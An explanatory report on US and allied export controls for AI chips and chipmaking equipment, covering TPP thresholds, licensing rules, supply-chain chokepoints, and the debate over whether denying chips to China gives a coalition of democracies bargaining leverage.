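# Withholding AI chips and chipmaking equipment as a coalition's leverage over non-members

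## What is withheld, from whom, and by which rules

Export controls on AI chips forbid companies to ship the processors used for modern AI, or the machines that make them, to certain countries and buyers without a government licence. The United States introduced the main controls in October 2022, chiefly against China, and has revised them every year since. Japan and the Netherlands, where several leading equipment makers have their factories, restrict some of the same machines.

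The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the controls within the US Commerce Department, has justified them mainly on military grounds. In its equipment rule, BIS (2023) said it aimed to make it harder for arms-embargoed countries to modernize their forces and violate human rights. Supporters now also see the controls as a source of bargaining power. Training and running an AI model takes large amounts of computing power, or compute, and a few firms in a few friendly countries supply nearly all of the most advanced chips. Supporters argue that if those countries sold freely to one another and refused outsiders, they would stay ahead in AI and could negotiate from strength. Critics reply that outsiders will smuggle chips, rent them or learn to make them, and that a country under this kind of pressure may not believe a friendly offer made later. Much of the dispute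 depends on the details of the rules, which have more gaps and are less collective than the phrase "chip ban" suggests.

### The chip and the firms behind it

AI chips do enormous amounts of one kind of arithmetic, the multiplication of large tables of numbers, which is most of the work in an AI model. Each entry in the resulting table is a running sum, built by repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to the total. Engineers call one such step a multiply-accumulate. An ordinary processor does relatively few of these steps at once. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that the American firm Nvidia first sold for video games, spreads them over thousands of small units working in parallel. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia added a specialized unit in 2017 that multiplied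 two four-by-four tables in one tick of the chip's clock, which takes 64 multiply-accumulates.

A large model is far too big to fit in the small memory on the processor itself, so its numbers must reach those units from elsewhere. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stores them in stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor and joined to it by a very wide connection. Even so, memory has improved more slowly than processing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took between 3.3 and 3.4 years to double. A processor with too little memory bandwidth sits idle waiting for data, so a country that can make the processor but not the memory lacks an essential part of an AI chip.

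Four kinds of firm make an AI chip. A designer such as Nvidia or AMD designs the circuits but owns no chip factory. A foundry prints them on silicon, and TSMC of Taiwan does this for Nvidia's leading chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which a packaging firm or the foundry itself then joins to the processor. Foundries and memory makers both depend on equipment makers, whose machines print, etch, deposit and inspect the layers of a chip. The hardest machines to replace are lithography machines, which use light to print the circuits. The older generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, while the newer one uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print finer features. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of EUV machines and has never had permission to sell one to China.

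A government can withhold finished chips, memory or chipmaking machines. Withholding chips deprives the buyer of computing power immediately, while withholding machines works more slowly, by making it harder for the buyer to produce substitutes.

### How the law measures a chip

A control needs a number that separates an AI chip from the processor in a laptop. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP):

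TPP = 2 × MAC TOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MAC TOPS × bit length. MAC TOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and the bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Nvidia rates the H100, its leading chip of 2022, at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800, which most people round to 16,000. The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the score is the same. If a chip's scores differ by bit length, the highest one counts.

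In October 2022, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H100's score, and could exchange data with neighbouring chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept the computing performance of its chips almost unchanged, slowed the links between them, and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that loophole by replacing the link-speed test with a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest listing now covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could divide one large processor into several small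 ones, each under the TPP threshold, and the buyer could wire them together.

Del Sozzo and colleagues used TPP to estimate how much performance the rules withhold per chip. Nvidia's best processor of 2025, the B300, scored 3.54 times as high as the best chip exportable under the 2022 rule, and 23.6 times as high as the best exportable under the rules of early 2025. The gap fell back to 3.54 after Washington agreed to let the more powerful H200 go to China, because the H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and the H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to pass the 2022 rule. These ratios compare the peak speed of single chips rather than countries' total compute, and they assume that the controls hold and that no other supplier makes up the difference.

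TPP also leaves out memory, a serious omission because memory is often the bottleneck. BIS partly fixed this in December 2024 by listing HBM itself, so Chinese firms could no longer freely buy foreign stacks to use with their own processors. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that older HBM2 stacks generally remain exportable, while later generations need a licence.

### Licences, named buyers and foreign factories

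The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS list goods and require a licence to ship them. AI chips are listed as 3A090 and computers that contain them as 4A090. The effect of a licence requirement depends on how BIS reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant can show why it should be granted, which in practice works as a ban. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application with no presumption either way. Some destinations have a presumption of approval, which makes the licence closer to a formality.

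A change of review policy can thus open a market without any change to the list. On 8 December 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell H200-class chips to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government. The rule that followed, published in the Federal Register (2026), kept the licence requirement but moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under a set limit from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the rule, the exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, send China and Macau no more than half the quantity it ships to US customers, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips.

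Other rules depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names companies and institutions that BIS considers a risk, and suppliers need a licence to sell to them, even for goods that neighbouring buyers can get freely. In November 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips to China, along with its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries. Companies not on the list may still face controls because of where they are headquartered. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS guidance from May 2026 confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates.

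A Taiwanese foundry can make a chip for a Chinese designer without anything crossing the US border, so controls limited to American goods would have little effect. The foreign direct product rule covers this case by applying US law to a foreign-made good if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or comes from a plant that relies on them. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American machines or design software, so the rule reaches nearly all of them.

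BIS has written several versions of the rule. One applies to companies on the Entity List. When BIS added 13 Chinese developers of AI chips to the list in October 2023, foundries abroad needed a BIS licence to supply them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Another version covers advanced chips themselves, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that these chips remain covered after a foreign manufacturer builds them into a server. The October 2022 rules also restricted what American citizens and firms may do for Chinese chipmaking, even where no American product is involved, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

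In May 2025, BIS warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend processors, the leading Chinese AI chips, risked breaking US law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). This was presumably because American technology had gone into making the chips.

### Three groups of countries

For most purposes the world falls into three groups: partners that can buy freely, countries that Washington refuses, and a large number in between.

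The group of countries refused AI chips is the easiest to define because BIS uses an existing list, sub-group D:5 in the American export regulations, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo. Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* explains that D:5 copies a State Department list and changes as soon as that list does. It includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti, Somalia and the Central African Republic, which are not seen as competitors in advanced AI. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 countries, including Cambodia, but the State Department lifted the arms embargo on Cambodia and BIS (2026) removed the country from D:5 in February. That leaves 23, and BIS treats Macau in the same way. Direct sales of AI chips to these places face a presumption of denial, apart from the exception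 for China and Macau.

No current rule lists the members of the free-trading group. The closest thing to such a list was in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. The rule would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for 18 partners. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists them: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would have faced national caps, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025).

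With the caps gone, the countries in between are treated very unevenly. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 destinations for which advanced chips need a licence whoever the buyer is. Roughly twenty remain after excluding the embargoed countries and Macau. They include Vietnam, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which came under the controls in 2023, and Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS added in November 2026 as likely smuggling routes. The Emirates need licences for most purchases but have a presumption of approval. An ordinary buyer in India, Poland or most of Africa needs no licence, though Washington nearly imposed that requirement in 2025 and could still do so. Because the 2018 Act lets BIS change its rules without prior notice and comment, a country's status can change within days.

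### The rules in order

The second round of rules began extending the chip controls to third countries. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) counted 43 countries under the controls in that round. The third round, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), focused on memory, equipment and foreign factories.

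| Date | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China | BIS |
| October 2023 | Density test replaces link speed; chip licences extend to 43 countries; tighter equipment rules | Mondaq |
| December 2024 | HBM comes under control; foreign direct product rule reaches further | BIS |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing, with 18 partners exempt | Mondaq |
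| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule; older controls stay | Mondaq |
| December 2025 | Trump announces H200-class sales to China for a 25% fee; the rule follows in January 2026 | Pillsbury |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent heavily to Chinese firms, and for five more countries; AI Diffusion Rule formally rescinded | Legal 500 |

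### A coalition only in part

Nearly every line of that table records an American decision. Allies have taken part mainly by restricting equipment. The US equipment rules of October 2023 appeared to be meant to match restrictions that Japan and the Netherlands had recently adopted. In September 2024 BIS issued another rule to align its list with controls implemented by international partners (Semiconductor Industry Association, *SIA Public Comments on GAAFET IFR*, 2024). Governments have tried to match their controls to one another, but these are national laws that no treaty binds them to keep, and each government can loosen its own.

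The Wassenaar Arrangement, the older multilateral body for such goods, cannot easily agree on these controls because it works by consensus and Russia is a participant, as the notes to BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses a tighter alternative proposed by the researcher Haydn Belfield, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield sees the American controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime for AI chips. Ansari places proposals of this kind at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. The foreign direct product rule already extends the American controls to the factories of Taiwanese and South Korean firms, which make most of the advanced chips and memory, whether or not their governments write matching controls.

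## The argument that withholding chips gives a coalition leverage

BIS made a military case for the controls but did not say what a group of countries might do with the advantage. People outside government have since proposed a strategy. The best known is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, who described it in October 2024. He and Anthropic have since expanded it from an alliance that withholds chips into something closer to a club, with benefits, duties and terms of admission.

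### From an entente to a club

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, expand quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. By powerful AI he means systems so capable that a data centre full of them would amount to "a country of geniuses". The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he called the stick. The carrot was a share of AI's benefits for every country that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until it was in their interest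 to accept the same bargain. They would stop competing with the democracies, receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

In this version, withholding chips gives the coalition time to build military superiority, but is not itself the threat or the reward. The adversary gives way because it expects to lose the contest in AI.

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to American ones at lower cost. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, Amodei argued, both it and the United States would have such AI, and he feared that China would pull ahead by directing more of its talent and capital to military uses. If China could not, only the United States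 and its allies would have such AI for a while, and their lead might become lasting because AI can help to build better AI. A footnote adds that the aim is to prevent military dominance, and that people in authoritarian countries should still receive the benefits of AI in science and medicine. This suggests that the coalition could offer those benefits without handing over chips.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In the favourable one, Washington tightens the controls, American models lead by 12 to 24 months, and China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The lead attracts partners, who enlarge both the market for American AI and the group of countries setting its rules. The United States then has "significant leverage" to bring Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, trade and strategic competition. In the unfavourable future, smuggled chips,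 rented chips and the copying of American models keep Chinese laboratories only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese systems win a large and growing share of poorer markets. Anthropic wrote both scenarios to support a policy, so they illustrate the argument rather than provide evidence for it.

Safety is part of the case too. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that American developers with a two-year lead, for example, might spend six months of it making their systems safe. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and he favoured some of each. Speeding up leaves less time for safety work, while export controls widen the lead without reducing that time. He also admitted that the plan "may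 be futile".

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. It proposes that coalition members share chips and equipment freely with one another and work together to deny them to adversaries. Members would also adopt compatible tests for dangerous AI, defend one another, coordinate economic policy and renounce AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit any country willing to meet its standards. Amodei wanted membership to be as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear, and he hoped the whole world would eventually join.

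The proposal's greatest strength is that it has a fallback. The coalition gets a settlement if China accepts the terms, but even if China refuses, Amodei still expects the democracies to be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" it. Critics dispute the fallback too. The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The Hopium Wars* that only the machines would win an AI race between the United States and China.

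### Who stands to gain

Anthropic competes with the laboratories that the controls hold back. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot have narrowed the gap with American models, often at a fraction of the cost, and threaten to take market share from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic also had investors to consider, since The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that it filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June 2026, shortly before the policy essay appeared.

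Anthropic would lose little from stricter controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, said that it had barred users in China and, in September 2025, extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities based there. It therefore has almost no Chinese business to protect. It also needs large numbers of AI chips, and when supply is short, every chip sold to a Chinese laboratory is one that an American laboratory cannot buy.

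Nvidia has the opposite interest. It reported a $4.5 billion charge for the quarter to April 2025, after Washington began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. These interests are a reason to check Anthropic's claims about China's weakness, and Nvidia's about China's strength, against other evidence, though either company may be right.

### Five premises

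To get from a refusal to sell chips to a concession from Beijing, supporters need five claims to hold.

1. Chips decide capability. A country with far fewer chips will build weaker models, and clever engineering will not make up the difference. Anthropic argues that researchers need compute to discover better algorithms, so a shortage of chips slows them twice. See *How far fewer chips become a lag in AI capability*.
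2. The coalition controls the chips. Its members make the advanced ones, agree to withhold them, and can stop smuggling and rental. See *The supply chain and the allies who must enforce the ban* and *Smuggling, rented computing and the effort to stop them*.
3. The lead lasts long enough. China cannot replace foreign chips and machines before AI becomes decisive. See *How fast China can replace foreign chips and equipment*.
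4. The coalition can turn its lead into concessions. See *Chips and minerals in US-China bargaining, 2025 and 2026*.
5. The excluded state believes the offer. It must expect the pressure to stop if it complies. See *Whether denial spoils a later offer of cooperation*.

A conclusion that depends on all five premises is less certain than any one of them. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This figure is only a warning against overconfidence, because the premises are not independent and each can be partly true.

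Which premises supporters need depends on the coalition's goal. A coalition that only wants to stay ahead needs neither concessions nor trust from China. Trading access to chips for concessions does require China's trust, but it can work with a smaller lead, because Beijing only has to want the chips more than what it would give up for them.

### Three uses of the same refusal

A coalition can withhold chips to keep a lead, to trade access for concessions, or to draw in new members. Each of these works differently, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating them all as one kind of leverage.

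Keeping a lead is hardly leverage in the usual sense. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), a founding work on threats, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between taking something by force and coercing someone into giving it up. Withholding chips to stay ahead is closer to force, because the coalition demands nothing of Beijing and can succeed without any change in Chinese policy.

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain that networks of finance, information and production tend to run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can monitor the traffic or cut a rival off. Farrell and Newman call cutting off a rival the chokepoint effect. Their examples include SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send payment instructions, which disconnected Iranian banks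 in 2012 under American and European pressure. TSMC and ASML are similar hubs in chip production, but neither is American, so Washington's hold on them depends on the foreign direct product rule and the cooperation of other governments. Cutting off a rival also gives it a reason to build a route around the hub.

A lead could become coercive if it persuaded the other side that competing was hopeless. Robert Pape described this mechanism in *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of coercive air campaigns, and expressed the target's decision as a formula:

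R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

A target of coercion weighs the benefit it hopes to secure by resisting, multiplied by its chance of securing it, against the losses resistance could bring, multiplied by the chance of suffering them. It concedes when the expected losses exceed the expected benefit. Punishment raises the expected losses. What Pape calls denial lowers the chance of securing the benefit by making the target's aim unattainable, and he found that in conventional wars it worked better than punishing civilians. Refusing to sell chips counts as denial in this sense only if it makes matching the United States in AI look out of reach.

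Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Beijing values parity in AI at 100, gives itself an even chance of reaching it, and is certain to lose 30 by trying. Resistance is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20, so Beijing keeps resisting. If the controls cut its chance to one in five, resistance is worth 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10, and a bargain becomes attractive. The entente's reasoning is essentially the same.

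The formula also shows a difficulty for Amodei, because the more decisive AI appears to be, the harder it is to persuade a rival to accept second place. In his June essay he compared a nation without powerful AI, facing one that has it, to medieval swordsmen fighting World War II Marines. A Chinese leader who believed this would put a far higher value on parity. At B = 200, even a one-in-five chance of parity is worth 40, which is more than the 30 China would lose by resisting, so resistance is again the better choice.

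Trading access is coercion in Schelling's full sense, which includes both deterrence, meant to stop an opponent from doing something, and compellence, meant to make it act. In the chip dispute, threatening to cut off remaining sales if China restricts its minerals is deterrence, while offering to lift controls in return for an AI treaty is compellence. A government can announce a deterrent threat and wait, but to compel, as with the treaty offer, it must usually set a deadline, say exactly what would satisfy it, and be believed when it promises to stop once the opponent has complied.

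Threatening sanctions also tends to work better than imposing them. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), the political scientist Daniel Drezner found that many disputes end before sanctions are imposed, and that these disputes produce larger concessions than those in which sanctions follow. Targets willing to give in usually do so early, so those still holding out when sanctions begin have often decided that they can bear them. China has been under chip controls since October 2022, so by this reasoning the existing controls are unlikely to win many new concessions. The coalition could still threaten to withhold what China can get now, such as H200-class chips, some DUV machines and equipment servicing.

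In his earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner argued that governments are keenest to sanction their adversaries but gain less from them than from friends. An adversary expects further conflict and fears that a concession now will weaken it later, while a friendly state has less reason to worry about this. If Drezner is right, a coalition that controls chips should have more influence over India, Brazil or the Gulf states than over China. This is encouraging for Amodei's plan to expand the coalition step by step, but less so for his hope that the most determined outsider will eventually join.

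### Where the uses conflict

The coalition can bargain with chips only if it is willing to release them, but releasing them shrinks its lead. The United States faced this conflict when it agreed to let H200s go to China, which gave up much of the performance gap that the controls had opened.

Supporters can try to escape the dilemma by keeping the chips but offering the products of AI, such as medicines and scientific advances. This is their best reply, and it fits Amodei's footnote of January 2025. It depends on Beijing accepting a permanent place behind the United States, and other advocates of pressure doubt that it would. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any agreement on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently second. He wants Washington to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both sides. His approach is closer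 to Drezner's findings, since the threat is most useful before Washington carries it out.

Closing every loophole at once, as Anthropic recommends, would therefore have a drawback that its scenarios leave out. Cutting off rented compute, older machines and servicing together might well widen the lead, but Washington would also be carrying out most of the threats it has left. After that, it could bargain only by offering relief, which would shrink the lead.

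In September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on AI developers to slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he urged Washington to refuse China both chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on remote access to foreign data centres. According to NDTV, he wanted the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". Yet in the same essay, as quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he writes that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". These two aims are compatible if a larger lead makes Beijing more willing to cooperate, but they conflict if it makes Beijing more determined to catch up.

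Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes the same tension in American policy. In it, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds contrast a transactional approach to China with strict enforcement of the controls, and think a middle path is more likely than either. A middle path may be a sensible compromise, but it serves neither purpose fully if Washington releases enough chips to narrow the lead and too few to win a large concession.

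Recruiting members also puts the coalition's lead at risk, because chips can leak from each new member. Stricter entry requirements protect the lead better but make fewer countries want to join. The United Arab Emirates is a test case because it is not a democracy, yet BIS gives it a presumption of approval for chips. Amodei warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that undemocratic governments could seize large data centres in their countries and use the AI inside for their own ends, though he ranked this danger well below the one from China.

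Countries considering membership will also ask whether the benefits are secure. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) mentions brief curbs on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which the American official Jacob Helberg defended as a way to keep infrastructure safe. Even a short interruption shows members that their access depends on decisions made elsewhere. A bargain with Beijing could trouble them too, because a country that accepted the coalition's duties to get chips has less reason to honour those duties if China can buy similar chips for a fee.

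### The case for selling instead

Nvidia and some American officials think that withholding chips destroys the leverage it is supposed to create. The economist Albert Hirschman provided the theory behind their view in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In his account, a country gains influence over its trading partners because it can interrupt a trade they would find hard to replace. By that reasoning, a country loses this influence once it stops selling, because it has no trade left to interrupt.

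Applied to chips, the argument is that Chinese developers who buy Nvidia's processors write their programs for Nvidia's software and find it hard to switch. Their money funds Nvidia's next generation of chips instead of going to Huawei. According to ChinaTalk's interviewer, Nvidia's position is that the fewer chips it sells in China, the more customers Huawei will have. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that Washington wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Dependent customers could later be threatened with a cut-off, and by Drezner's reasoning that threat would be stronger than a ban already in force.

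Amodei's main reply is that China would probably catch up in chips too late to matter much. In the ChinaTalk interview he granted that it would probably do so over 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period to fall in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. On this view, selling chips in those years to preserve influence in the 2030s would give up the contest in order to keep a market. *The Adolescence of Technology* likens such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American company made the missile casings.

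Much therefore depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. If Amodei's dates are right, delaying China by a few years is worth more than keeping it as a loyal customer. If AI spreads more slowly, through many ordinary uses over decades, the case for selling becomes much stronger, and his own forecast that China will eventually catch up supports it.

Amodei also argues that selling chips is a poor way to make a buyer dependent, because the seller cannot take them back. A company that rents computing power from an American cloud provider can lose it at once. A company that owns enough chips can go on training "model after model", and one that owns chipmaking machines is more independent still. For this reason, in 2025 he was less worried about rental than about sales, although he wanted rental stopped before it grew large. The distinction is sound, but there is still a case for selling, because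 chips age quickly and a laboratory that wants to stay near the front must keep buying new ones. The seller therefore has little leverage in any given month but more over several years, so the argument again depends on timing.

Anthropic also doubts that sales would slow China's effort to make its own chips. Beijing launched its large chip programmes years before the 2022 controls, so the controls cannot have prompted them. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who welcomed American chips and dismissed the worry that importing them would hold back self-sufficiency. If he is right, China can buy American chips while developing its own, and would not become dependent as Lutnick hoped. Beijing may not allow such dependence anyway. NDTV reports that it has avoided the H200s that Trump was willing to sell, in order to develop its own industry.

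Anthropic accepts much of the case for selling to other countries. It urges Washington to promote exports of American AI, arguing that "locking in" American infrastructure now would deny Chinese companies a foothold abroad. Huawei has already bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, according to NDTV, and Washington hurried to make a counteroffer. A country such as Egypt can use each supplier's offer to seek better terms from the other, which limits how much the coalition can penalise it for staying outside.

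## The supply chain and the allies who must enforce the ban

A coalition can withhold only what its members make, and no member makes everything that an AI chip needs. The US government knew this when it imposed controls alone in October 2022. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes an American official who told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

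### Lithography

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The finest lines it can print in one pass depend on its light and its optics:

half-pitch = k × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Engineers can lower k by refining the process, though never below 0.25 in a single pass. The best DUV machines raise NA to 1.35 by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion. With 193-nanometre light and k at 0.3, they print a half-pitch of about 43 nanometres. At the same k, an EUV machine with 13.5-nanometre light and an NA of 0.33 prints about 12.

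The most important denial in the export-control regime is the Dutch government's refusal, since 2019, to let ASML sell EUV machines to China. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by amuse on X, says Washington had to persuade the Dutch because the machine bound for a Chinese customer contained too little American content for the US to block the sale under the rules of the time. It says Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed.

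DUV machines come from ASML and Nikon of Japan, and China has many. Chinese chipmakers print finer lines with them by splitting one layer's pattern into several coarser ones and printing these in turn. Each extra pass takes time and adds errors. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, industry insiders put the yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer, at about 40% with this method, compared with the usual 80%. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes Huawei's AI processors this way. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese firms have reached the limit of their tools and "are not able to shrink any more."

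The Netherlands has required licences for ASML's best DUV machines since 2023, and for two older immersion models since 2024. Less capable DUV machines remain on sale. Hindustan Times reports an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that no Chinese immersion machine is in confirmed volume production.

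### Etching, deposition and inspection

Between exposures, other machines etch material away, deposit new layers and check the result. The leading makers of these machines are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. A factory that splits one layer into several exposures has to etch and coat more often, so a country without EUV machines needs more of this equipment to make the same number of chips.

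The United States bars the sale of chipmaking tools to Chinese factories that make advanced chips and forbids American firms to service tools already there. China can still buy many machines for making older kinds of chip, and Japan licenses some exports that the United States would refuse. Substitutes for lithography machines are harder to build than substitutes for other tools, and Chinese toolmakers have made the most progress in etching and deposition. They still buy foreign parts, including the radio-frequency generators that power an etching chamber and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer flat. A government that wanted to slow them could withhold these parts too.

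### Foundries and memory

TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge processors, with Samsung and Intel well behind. Chinese customers can still order phone and car chips from it, but not AI chips above the American thresholds, and Huawei needs a licence for any order. To stop customers from disguising AI chips as other products, BIS told foundries in January 2025 to presume that any processor made at 16 nanometres or finer is controlled unless an approved designer or packager attests that it is not. China's substitute for TSMC is SMIC, whose output depends on the machines described above.

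The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make, apply only to recent stacks sold on their own. A stack joined to a processor counts as part of the processor, so China still gets foreign HBM inside any AI chip that Washington lets it buy, such as the H200. The stacks are hard to make because a firm must produce very good memory chips and then join many of them vertically with few defects. China's memory maker CXMT is trying to make them and needs foreign equipment.

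### Why a machine counts for more than a chip

Withholding a chipmaking machine deprives the buyer of every chip the machine would have helped to make. To illustrate with invented round numbers, suppose a DUV lithography machine exposes 250 wafers an hour for 6,000 hours a year, each wafer passes through it 50 times, and each holds 60 large processors. The machine then handles 30,000 finished wafers a year, which at a yield of 40% carry 720,000 working processors. That output also depends on many other machines, but if the factory lacks any one that it cannot replace, the rest are held up. A lithography machine can also work for decades, while chips go out of date within a few years.

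Refusing to sell China more machines now would not affect the 340 that its factories already own. The coalition could reduce those machines' output only by withholding spare parts, software updates and the engineers who keep them adjusted. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls servicing a major gap in the controls, because ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to maintain tools in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, including tools they can no longer sell there.

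How fast output would fall without servicing is uncertain. Chinese factories could train their own engineers and strip some machines for parts. A lithography veteran cited by Hindustan Times, who writes under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein, expects the tools to pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company that could hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and mine their data. In that case, ending service would hurt Chinese production at first but help Chinese toolmakers later. Whether that is worthwhile for the coalition depends on how soon AI becomes decisive, which Amodei and the advocates of selling also disagree about.

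### What allied governments can do in law

Allies can list a machine and require a licence to export it, and CSIS found that most of them can do this even for goods that no multilateral agreement covers. The European Union cannot order such a control on chip technology, but its members may adopt one for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used that power in June 2023. Japan used a 1949 foreign-exchange law to require export licences for 23 types of equipment.

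The allies' powers beyond their export control lists are much weaker. A national list covers goods that leave the country, and no ally has a real equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule, so a company can move production abroad and sell from there. In 2019, Japan required licences for certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea.

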